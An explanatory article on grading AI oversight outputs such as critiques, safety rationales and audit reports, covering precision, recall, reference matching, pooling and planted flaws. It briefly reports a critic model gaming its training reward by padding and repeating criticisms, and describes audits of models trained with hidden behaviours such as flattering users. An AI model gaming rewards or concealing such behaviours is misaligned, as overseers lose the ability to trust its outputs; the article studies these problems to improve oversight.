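# Grading critiques, explanations, safety rationales and audit reports when many different answers are correct

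## Why do critiques, explanations and audit reports have many correct answers?

People who oversee an AI system mostly work from texts about it. A developer reads a list of bugs in code that a model wrote, and a company's board reads an argument that the next model is safe to release. An *oversight output* is any text that a person or a machine writes to help someone judge an AI system or its work. The main kinds are critiques, explanations, safety rationales and audit reports. A bad one can mislead the overseer, so researchers need ways to grade them. Comparing each output with a single correct answer doesn't work, because two good critiques of the same program may not share any *points* (separate claims, such as individual criticisms). Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, a benchmark for critiques, attribute the difficulty to the open-ended nature of the task, which has no single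 true answer to grade against.

### Four kinds of text

A critique lists what is wrong with a piece of work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from reviews of one physical-science paper. A human referee wanted a comparison with an established simulation method, and an AI reviewer warned that a central matrix calculation could fail as the simulation added more and more similar cases to its data. Journals and conferences have gathered such reviews for years, so much of the evidence about critiques comes from peer review. Programmers also use AI-written critiques on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained to comment on proposed code changes. By October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

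An explanation gives the reasons for a system's behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, works out which person in a sentence receives something. One explanation attributes the skill to many components, mostly in the network's early layers. Researchers use such explanations to understand models. The European Union's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to document their general logic for regulators, and gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations".

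A safety rationale argues that a system is safe enough for some use. Engineers in older industries call the full-length version a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". Carmakers and healthcare providers write them, and AI companies have begun to. Anthropic gives a short rationale in the document it published with its model Claude Fable 5.1. The company rates the risk from automated AI research as low, on the grounds that the model remains well below the company's human researchers and engineers and speeds up their work only in line with existing trends. Executives rely on such arguments when deciding on a release, and outsiders read them to judge the decision.

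An audit report sets out what an investigator found. It can be as short as one sentence, such as "this model flatters its users". In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent question each model and then name the behaviour it suspected. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a full-scale report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need audits.

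### Where the differences come from

Most work has more than one flaw, and a critic with limited time reports only a few. For example, one referee might notice a missing comparison while another notices a gap in a proof. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) and other studies have found that expert reviewers of the same paper rarely raise the same criticism.

How much two critiques differ also depends on how finely their points are categorized. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorted the checkable criticisms in reviews for NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference, into broader or narrower categories. With 50 broad categories, 22% of one reviewer's points fell into a category that another reviewer of the same paper had also raised. With 6,000 narrow categories, the figure for the same reviews was 2%. But broad categories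 exaggerate agreement. With 50 categories, 12% of a reviewer's points also matched a review of a different paper, so more than half of the apparent agreement came from complaints general enough to fit almost any submission.

Explanations also vary in level of detail, and Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, accept that several can coexist when they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. But their experiments also found incompatible explanations with the same goal and level of detail. They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and then searched through the possible explanations. Many different parts of the network reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. A single part allowed several readings of what its neurons computed, and two rival algorithms both got perfect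 scores on the standard causal test.

Mahale found a similar problem in GPT-2 small. Two analysts who apply the same tool to the same model, with different but defensible settings, would reach different official statements about 73% of the time. The two most common statements contradicted each other, with one placing the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. The study covers one small model and one task, so the figure may not carry over to current systems. Still, a grader has to distinguish outputs that differ because there is a lot to report from outputs that contradict each other when the available tests cannot determine which is wrong. It would be too generous to call all the outputs correct in the second case.

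Different readers also need different answers. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argue that no single explanation suits everyone. In a NIST example, a doctor may want only the technical grounds for a recommended treatment, while the patient wants to know how it will affect their life. Brundage and colleagues would give a company's board the full audit report and the public a standard summary of its scope, conclusions and level of assurance. Because the summary is meant to leave out detail, a grader would be wrong to mark it down for doing so.

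Even when the reader and level of detail are fixed, people disagree about what matters. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two objections to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. The first is that we care about more than consequences, as our reactions to certain thought experiments suggest. The second is that the theory struggles when the amounts of good at stake are infinite. Cooper and colleagues call both objections sensible, but consider the first more central and the second easier to make solid. Two graders could agree on all of that and still rank the objections in opposite orders.

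Safety rationales can also vary because different arguments can lead to the same conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three claims: that a system lacks the ability to do harm, that safeguards would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to try. A company might have good grounds for any of them.

### Four qualities in one grade

A single grade for an oversight output usually combines four judgments: whether its points are true, whether they are important, whether it gives enough evidence for them, and whether it leaves out anything it should contain.

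Kim and colleagues judged most of these separately. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, then judged whether the evidence was sufficient for those with at least some significance. The best-rated human reviewer of each paper was correct more often than an AI reviewer built on GPT-5.2 (92.3% of criticisms against 86.2%), but the AI scored higher on significance (1.61 against 1.39). The AI also had a larger share of criticisms with top marks on all three counts (60.0% against 48.2%).

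That last comparison doesn't measure completeness, because it uses the share of criticisms that were top-rated. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews averaged almost nine. The best human reviewers are far ahead on the number of top ratings, with 544 to the AI's 259. An author who wants few weak criticisms could therefore choose a different reviewer from the same data than one who wants to hear about every serious problem.

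A report can also reach a correct conclusion on inadequate evidence, which a grader who looks only at conclusions would miss. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish it. The report relied on an internal survey that METR thought too small and too coarse, and its summary counted a missing response as a "no". METR's own confidence came partly from later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also found that the argument left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. In a review of a different Anthropic report two months earlier, METR (2026) had also accepted the overall conclusion but found several of the supporting claims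 weak.

Importance is the easiest of the four to forget, because a true statement looks like a good one. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a correct comment can be worse than none. In their example, a complaint about a typo in someone's personal research notebook takes up the reader's attention without improving anything that matters.

### Three uses of a grade

How much each quality should count depends on what the grade is for. Sheshadri and colleagues grade audits to rank tools. They ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and it identified the hidden behaviour in 58.0% of runs with the best tool and 35.5% with ordinary chat alone. A comparison like this can still rank the tools correctly when a fair number of grades are wrong, because the errors tend to average out unless they favour one tool.

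Other grades are used in training, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Trębacz and colleagues accept false alarms from the automated checks they use in training because they want to catch as many mistakes as possible. They chose to limit false alarms in the reviewer that developers see, because people stop using a noisy tool. Training also changes what a grade means, because the model learns whatever earns high scores, even if the designers didn't intend it.

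Other readers have a single report and must decide whether to rely on it, as METR did with Anthropic's. Errors can't average out over one report, so knowing that the company's reports are usually sound helps little if this one is based on a bad survey.

### Precision, recall, agreement and proxies

*Precision* is the share of an output's points that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the known correct points that the output contains. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) measures both by breaking critiques into small units of information. Precision is then the share of a critique's units that are factual. Recall is the share of the units in a *reference*, a critique accepted in advance as good, that also appear in the critique being graded.

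*F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays closer to the lower of the two than the ordinary average does. If a critique of a program with forty known flaws makes ten points and eight are right, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.5, but F1 is 0.32.

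Grading methods differ in what they count as correct. A grading prompt in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives credit only for points that match an argument in the reference, so a true point missing from the reference lowers precision. *The Critique of Critique* would count the same point as correct.

F1 also treats all points as equally valuable, which no developer does. Trębacz and colleagues prefer to weigh the costs of each comment:

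$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

By this reasoning, a comment with an even chance of being right is well worth posting if it concerns possible data loss and takes a minute to check, but not if it concerns only style.

When no answer key exists, researchers often fall back on *agreement*, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a second scientist re-rated 908 of the criticisms, and the pairs agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. That sounds better than it is. The raters marked most criticisms correct, and two people who each say "correct" nine times in ten will agree on about 80% of cases even if neither reads the paper. *Chance-corrected agreement* allows for this. Its best-known form, Cohen's kappa, is

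$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect from chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For correctness it was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues put more trust in another correction, Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one answer dominates. It came to 0.82.

Experts probably agree less about importance than about truth, but the evidence for this is weaker than the raw percentages suggest. The scientists agreed on significance 59.9% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.44, and both figures are far below those for correctness. Kappa, at 0.31 for significance, shows no such gap. Some of the difference in raw agreement must also come from the scale, since three levels of significance leave more room to disagree than a yes or no on correctness.

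Brundage and colleagues suggest agreement between auditors as one measure of audit quality. But two auditors with the same blind spot will agree even when both miss a problem. It also matters whether the measure compares the criticisms auditors raise or their judgments of a given criticism, because experts who would never have raised the same criticism can still agree that it is correct once they see it.

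A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the quality we want to measure. OpenAI wants to know whether its code reviewer's comments are useful. It can count how often the author changes the code after a comment, which happens in 52.7% of cases. The two are surely correlated, but an author may change harmless code to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a real bug because a deadline is near.

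### Two critiques of one system

Suppose a system has exactly six flaws, A to F. Critique X names A, D and E. Critique Y names A and B, and makes two false claims. Only flaw A appears in both critiques.

Which critique is better depends partly on how serious each flaw is, and the letters don't show that. B might leak users' private data, while D and E might be spelling mistakes in a menu. Someone who reads Y will waste time on two problems that don't exist, but will fix the leak. Someone who reads X will waste no time on false claims, but won't hear about the leak.

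## What does a comparison with reference answers miss?

A common way to grade an open-ended text is to compare it with one that people already accept as good. For a critique, the reference is usually a human expert's critique of the same work. Researchers often know this is a simplification. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a test of AI reviews on 20 computer architecture papers, lists "Human review is ground truth" among its assumptions and adds that human reviews are subjective and vary. References remain popular because, once they exist, a program can grade any number of new outputs against them without an expert.

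### From shared words to shared points

The oldest automatic comparisons count shared words. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translations. It takes every sequence of one to four words in the new text and checks which of them also occur in the reference. If $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences that do, then

$$\text{BLEU} = b \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

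where $b$ is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for grading summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference turns up in the new text. Its ROUGE-L version uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Neither measure shows whether two sentences make the same point. Suppose the reference answer is "the loop never ends when the list is empty". A critic who writes "an empty list makes the loop run forever" has found the same bug, but only four of those eight words occur in the reference. "The loop never ends when the list is sorted" shares eight of its nine words with the reference but describes a different bug.

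The problem is worse when a text has many possible flaws and the reference mentions only one. In an example from *CRScore* (2024), a model commented that one condition in a code change was odd and would rarely be true. The comment was valid, but its BLEU score against the single reference was 0.0458. The references can also be poor. *DeepCRCEval* (2024) examined two standard collections of programmers' review comments and found that only 64% of the comments in one and 39% in the other concerned defects or improvements to the code. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) replaced BLEU and ROUGE with counts of the known bugs a review included and the false alarms it raised.

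Embedding similarity depends less on exact wording. A language model turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. BERTScore, a well-known version, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. But a true and a false criticism of the same experiment can still score as very similar.

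*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 AI reviewers on papers from two machine-learning conferences. GPT-5.2 came last on BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure word overlap, but first when a model grader compared the substance of the reviews with the human ones. Llama-3.3-70B, a much weaker model, came first on both word-overlap measures but scored below the human reviewers on substance. On BERTScore, less than two points on a 100-point scale separated the best reviewer from the worst. The model grader came from the same company as GPT-5.2, so the size of GPT-5.2's lead is open to doubt. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro also beat Llama easily on substance and lost to it on both word-overlap measures.

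Most recent work compares points instead of words. A language model splits the new output and the reference into points, then identifies which points in the output make the same claim as one in the reference. Precision and recall are calculated from these matches.

These scores depend heavily on what counts as the same point. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, they have criticized the same thing for different reasons. In Kim and colleagues' study of *Nature*-family papers, three AI reviewers together criticized the same part of the paper as 83.0% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46.3% of cases. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which two concerns match exactly if fixing one would also fix the other. Even then, 59% of the matching errors Jin found came from pairs in which one concern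 included the other's complaint but added further demands.

A vague point can also match several reference points at once. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, found that one broad sentence of praise from an AI reviewer matched six separate strengths that human reviewers had described. They therefore compared only weaknesses, where this happened much less. They also tried three ways of matching on the same reviews. The estimated share of human criticisms that the AI reviews covered was 13% using shared words, 36% using embeddings, and 37% using a language model that had read the paper. Despite their similar totals, the last two methods often matched different criticisms, and their agreement on individual matches was only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

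Despite these difficulties, a human reference can help a model grader a lot. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this on 49 critiques that its researchers had marked as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 36 of them correctly when it judged them directly, and 45 when it compared their main arguments with a human critique. GPT-5 mini improved from 24 to 42. The sample is small, but the gains are too large to dismiss. However, the task suits references unusually well, because each critique only had to explain why one of two chatbot answers was better. There are fewer valid points to make about that than about a research paper or a large program.

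### Scoring critiques X and Y

The system in the last section's example has exactly six flaws, A to F. Critique X names A, D and E. Critique Y names A and B but also makes two false claims. Suppose the reference is one expert's list of flaws: A, B and C.

X shares only point A with the expert. That is one of X's three points and one of the expert's three, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.33. Y shares A and B, so its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.57. Y scores much higher than X, although half of Y's points are false.

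Against the full list of six flaws, X has a precision of 1 and a recall of 3/6, for an F1 of 0.67. Y has a precision of 2/4 and a recall of 2/6, for an F1 of 0.40. The ranking reverses because the expert hadn't noticed D and E, so the first comparison counted them as errors, just like Y's false claims.

| Reference | F1 of X | F1 of Y |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's list (A, B, C) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Several experts' combined list (A to E) | 0.75 | 0.44 |
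| Confirmed points from X and Y (A, B, D, E) | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| All six flaws | 0.67 | 0.40 |

A real grader almost never has the full list of flaws. The two middle rows show older remedies, which rank the answers correctly in this case without finding every flaw.

### Several references, weights and pools

The simplest remedy is to ask more people. Deng and colleagues sorted criticisms into 23 categories and found that one reviewer covers 5.1 of them on average, while all the reviewers of a paper together cover 9.2. Because most categories are still empty, they skip any category that no human commented on. This keeps the grader from penalizing an AI reviewer for a point that has no reference, but the point doesn't raise the reviewer's quality score either.

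Adding references also adds mistakes. In 22% of the papers, Deng and colleagues found at least one wrong criticism because another reviewer had contradicted it. They used the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary written before the decision, to remove such criticisms, but mistakes that nobody had contradicted remained.

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed a more refined use of several references in 2004, for grading summaries. In their Pyramid method, several people summarize the same text, and annotators list the separate facts, or content units, that the summaries contain. Each unit gets a weight equal to the number of people who included it. A new summary scores

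$$\frac{\text{total weight of its units}}{\text{largest total weight possible with that many units}}$$

Suppose three experts list the flaws A, B, C; A, C, D; and A, B, E. If each flaw's weight is the number of experts who listed it, A has a weight of 3, B and C have 2, and D and E have 1. X's points have a total weight of 5, and the highest possible total for three points is 7, so X scores 0.71. Y's points also total 5, but the highest possible total for four points is 8, so Y scores 0.63. X is only slightly ahead because B counts as much as D and E together.

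The weights are based on the idea that people mention what matters most. This is sensible for summaries, whose writers have all read the same text and choose what to keep. But critics can miss a flaw because it is hard to see, so F could be the worst flaw in the system even though its weight here is zero.

Researchers who study search engines faced a similar problem, since nobody can read a million documents to find every relevant one. They solved it with pooling, which is used in TREC, a series of search contests that NIST has run since 1992. The organizers collect the top results from all the competing systems, and assessors judge everything in this pool. The scoring treats documents outside the pool as irrelevant.

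To pool X and Y, an expert would check all their points, confirm A, B, D and E, and reject the two false claims. X would then get 0.86 and Y 0.50. Both scores are too high because the pool lacks C and F, which neither critique found. Justin Zobel reported the same pattern for TREC in 1998. The comparisons between systems looked reliable, but they overstated recall because the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. Pooling can also underrate later critiques. A new critique that named only C and F would score zero until someone added them to the pool, even though both points are right.

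### What 45 scientists found

Kim and colleagues did something close to pooling. They had scientists rate both the human and the AI criticisms, rather than assuming that the human reviewers were right. The 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, each rated papers from their own subfield. The AI reviewers were agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They saw the version of each paper that the journal's referees had seen, along with any supplementary files and code.

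In the second of the three rating steps, a correct criticism got 2 for significance if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if it was a marginal matter such as a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out. In the third step, which rated the evidence, two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 88.0% of the time. As with correctness, the two measures that correct for chance agreement differed widely, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.86.

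| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is too large to attribute to chance. All three models now have successors, so the overlap between reviewers matters more for grading than which reviewer scored highest.

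Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another human's review of the same paper. If a grader used one referee's report as the reference for another, the second referee would get a recall of about 0.26. Both referees are experts chosen by a *Nature*-family journal, so a score that low can't mean the review is bad. An AI reviewer covered 27.1% of a human's criticisms, about the same as another human did.

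The human reviews contained no match for 26.0% of the AI criticisms. The scientists judged 81.8% of these unmatched criticisms correct, against 84.4% of the matched ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So about a fifth of all the AI criticisms were correct but would have counted as errors in a comparison with the human reviews. This share is based on every available human review, up to three per paper, and would be much larger with only one.

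The unmatched criticisms were slightly less important. Among correct criticisms, 57.6% of the unmatched ones got the top mark for significance, compared with 63.5% of the matched ones. In a related result, Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5's reviews covered 46% of the human criticisms classed as essential but only 12% of the minor ones. Pyramid weights therefore have some basis, since people tend to converge on serious problems. But a gap of six percentage points is too small to justify giving an unmatched criticism no credit.

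A valuable criticism can match nothing in the reference answers. One paper in the study proposed using a neural network to compute how electrons behave in solids. GPT-5.2 read the submitted code and noticed that the central formula in the text didn't match the written algorithm, so readers couldn't tell which version had produced the results. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism was impressed and said that reading the code takes too much time to do regularly.

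### Long lists and familiar points

A reviewer can raise recall just by saying more. Fichtl and colleagues compared GPT-5's reviews with human ones on 50 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 words per ICLR review, while humans wrote about 450. Its reviews contained a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in the human reviews. They covered 52% of the weaknesses that the ICLR reviewers had raised, while another human reviewer covered 27%. At *Nature Communications* the figures were 33% and 14%.

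To control for length, Fichtl and colleagues calculated what each review would cover if it contained only as many criticisms as the average human review of that paper. They call this number $K$, and average over every possible choice of $K$ criticisms from the review. If $m$ of a review's $N$ criticisms match a particular human concern, then the share of choices that cover this concern is

$$1 - \binom{N-m}{K} \Big/ \binom{N}{K}$$

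For example, if $K$ is 9 and one of a review's 36 criticisms matches a concern, the review gets a quarter of the credit for that concern. With this adjustment, Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored about the same as the human reviewers.

The adjustment may be too harsh on a well-organized review, because it treats the first and last criticisms as equally likely to be read, even though authors with little time start at the top. Jin's alternative is to score only the few concerns that the review presents as most severe, which also tests whether the reviewer can tell what matters.

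A critique can make more points without padding. Kim and colleagues built an automatic benchmark from their data. Its precision is based on a model grader's judgement of whether each AI criticism is correct, significant and well supported, and its recall is the share of the best human criticisms that the AI also makes. When they raised the limit for a GPT-5.4 reviewer from 5 criticisms to 15, it made 7.4 per paper instead of 3.6. Recall rose from 27% to 42%, and precision stayed at around 95%. Another tool made 18.6 criticisms per paper, but its recall was only 41% and its precision 58%. Precision distinguishes the two tools because a good criticism counts even if no human made it.

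A model rewarded for matching reference critiques can learn to write long lists of criticisms. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* at first rewarded a model for recall against human critiques. The model learned to produce too many criticisms, and its results on other tests got worse as its reward went up. The paper then switched to F1, which penalizes unmatched points, but in long training runs the model began to repeat the same criticism. The paper therefore had the model that did the matching check for repeats first. With these changes, a small model trained with the human critiques picked the better of two answers 73.8% of the time on held-out data, compared with 71.3% for one trained without them.

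Comparison with references also favours conventional points. A complaint that fits almost any paper, such as a request for more experiments, has a good chance of matching something in the reference. A specific observation that took hours to work out is much less likely to match. Generic complaints are also easy to produce. Fichtl and colleagues searched Llama 4 Scout's reviews of the 50 ICLR papers for stock phrases, such as calls for a more detailed analysis, and found each phrase in 9 to 37 of the reviews.

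Matching also doesn't measure how much weight a critic gives each point. Jin tested AI reviewers on 48 papers about AI safety, half of which had been accepted by conferences. On the accepted papers, most of the systems presented between 25% and 55% of their concerns as reasons to reject, though the officials who made the decisions had treated none of the reviewers' concerns that way. Among the systems built on Claude Opus, the one with the highest share of such concerns (49%) also tied for the highest recall on rejected papers. These percentages are approximate because Jin had to infer the severity of many concerns from their wording. Still, an author who trusted that system would have found many real problems but badly misjudged how serious they were.

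### Later work as the reference

Some researchers use later events as their reference. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *IdeaTaste* for research proposals, where, as with critiques, many different answers can be good. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. The reference was the papers that people in those areas published in 2026. No committee has to decide in advance which ideas are good, and the cutoff can move forward every year.

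A language model compared each human paper with the most similar proposals on five features: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Each feature was weighted by $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the fraction of human papers that match another human paper on that feature, so rarer matches counted for more. This weighting is the reverse of the Pyramid method's and removes most of the reward for conventional points.

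Zhong and colleagues also scored the human papers against one another, which gave 11% to 14%. Without that baseline, any score for the AI proposals would look very low. The proposals reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the choice of literature to cite. Length helped less here than in peer review, as collections of proposals up to 17 times larger matched only slightly more human ideas. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), which also scores ideas against later papers, avoids the length problem by allowing at most five ranked ideas per attempt.

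Zhong and colleagues separately tested whether a match with later papers shows quality. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, proposals that matched a human paper averaged 39.2 overall, and those that matched none averaged 37.9. The difference was larger for the chance of success, which reviewers put at 54.2 for matched proposals and 46.6 for unmatched ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities.

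That conclusion is reasonable for expected success, but the overall ratings give it little support. Matching was even worse at ranking models. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and got the highest rating of any model, 46.9, not far below the 49.5 for the human papers. What a field publishes next also depends on its funding and habits, so a proposal can fail to match the reference just because it is unfashionable.

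### Sending unmatched points to experts

A defender of references could propose a simple repair, in which the program handles the matches and experts check the unmatched points. In the example, an expert would confirm X's D and E and reject Y's two false claims. With D and E added to the list, X gets 0.75 and Y gets 0.44, which puts them in the right order.

Having experts check only the unmatched criticisms seems manageable for a study of moderate size. Kim and colleagues' scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes each. AI reviewers made about 1,030 of those criticisms, and roughly 270 of these matched no human criticism. At the same rate, checking only those 270 would take about 43 hours. It would actually take longer, because an expert has to read the paper however few of its criticisms need checking. For training, where a model may write millions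 of critiques, checking every unmatched point isn't feasible.

The experts also need to know the field well. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The criticism was accurate, and a general scientist might well have agreed with it, but the specialist called it irrelevant because CERN keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to release it.

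A more serious weakness of sending only the unmatched criticisms to experts is that it assumes the matched ones are correct. In Kim and colleagues' data, about 16% of the AI criticisms that matched a human one were wrong, close to the 18% among those that didn't. Because there were many more matched criticisms, they accounted for roughly 70% of the AI reviewers' errors, and the experts would never see them. Checking a random sample of the matched criticisms as well would at least show how common these errors are, and could help correct for errors in the matching itself.

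Given enough time, experts can correct measured precision in this way, but not measured recall. They judge only the points in front of them, and nobody in the example has mentioned F. X's recall therefore looks like 3/5 when it is really 3/6, and a grader can't tell unless someone deliberately put F into the system.

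## Does planting a known flaw make grading reliable?

A *planted flaw* is an error or hidden behaviour that researchers put into a system on purpose. They then ask for a critique or an audit and check whether it identifies the flaw. Because they know what they planted, they don't need a reference critique, and they can apply the same check to two outputs that have no points in common.

If researchers had planted flaw F in the running example, both critiques would fail the test. If they had planted B, Y would pass and X would fail, even though half of Y's points are false. Whether a critique finds a single planted flaw is therefore weak evidence of its quality. But over many systems and flaws, the share of planted flaws that a critic finds should approach its true recall. If each of the six flaws were equally likely to be the planted one, X would pass half the time and Y a third of the time.

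In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a similar method for software, now known as error seeding. Suppose testers find 8 of 10 planted bugs, along with 20 natural ones. Their recall is about 0.8, so the program probably had about 20/0.8 = 25 natural bugs, of which five remain. The estimate is only good if the planted bugs are as easy to find as the natural ones.

### CriticGPT

The best-known test of this kind for critiques comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) and is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on human ratings of its answers, and a rater who misses a bug rewards the wrong answer. Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's later code reviewer, say that CriticGPT influenced their methods but was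 designed for simpler tasks and wasn't fit for practical use.

OpenAI paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. After inserting a bug, the contractor described it as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. The contractors also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

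The contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on several separate questions:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
- Did it contain a fake problem?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

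The separate questions distinguished a critique that missed a serious bug from one that found it but also made a false claim. McAleese and colleagues used the overall ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which critiques people will prefer. They then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

For comparison, contractors from the same pool also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of most of the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The choice of bugs can't explain this result, since using bugs that an AI critic sometimes misses should have helped the humans. Training on bugs planted in the same way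 gave CriticGPT an advantage, but ChatGPT had no such training and still did better than the contractors.

McAleese and colleagues say the contractors did poorly mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library and some of the bugs were hard.

A second test used natural errors, which ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier rater had noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. The 63% figure for natural errors in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, is from a comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT.

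CriticGPT's lead over humans was much smaller on natural errors than on planted ones. But a person had already caught every bug in the natural set, so it left out the bugs that people tend to miss, where an AI critic could help most. The smaller lead therefore doesn't mean the larger figure was wrong.

### Where raters agree

A known bug makes raters more consistent. McAleese and colleagues had different contractors rate the same critiques and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Agreement was clearly higher on whether a critique had caught the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or invented a problem.

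Raters also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of a planted bug to refer to. They often disagreed about critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code that had low ratings and no bug description. The description may not account for the whole difference, because the code differed too. Each altered program contained a definite bug, which may make critiques of it easier to rank.

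The extra consistency probably helped in training too. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model. But they graded this experiment with GPT-4 and didn't repeat it with human raters.

The planted bug makes it easy to decide whether a critique found it. Raters still have to judge the critique's other points, and the contractors agreed much less on those.

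### Finding more by claiming more

Grading by planted flaws favors critiques that make many claims, as comparison with a reference does. McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug. Models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones, both planted and naturally occurring.

They therefore built a way to control the trade-off. CriticGPT wrote 28 candidate critiques of each program, and a search procedure chose the one with the highest value of

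$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

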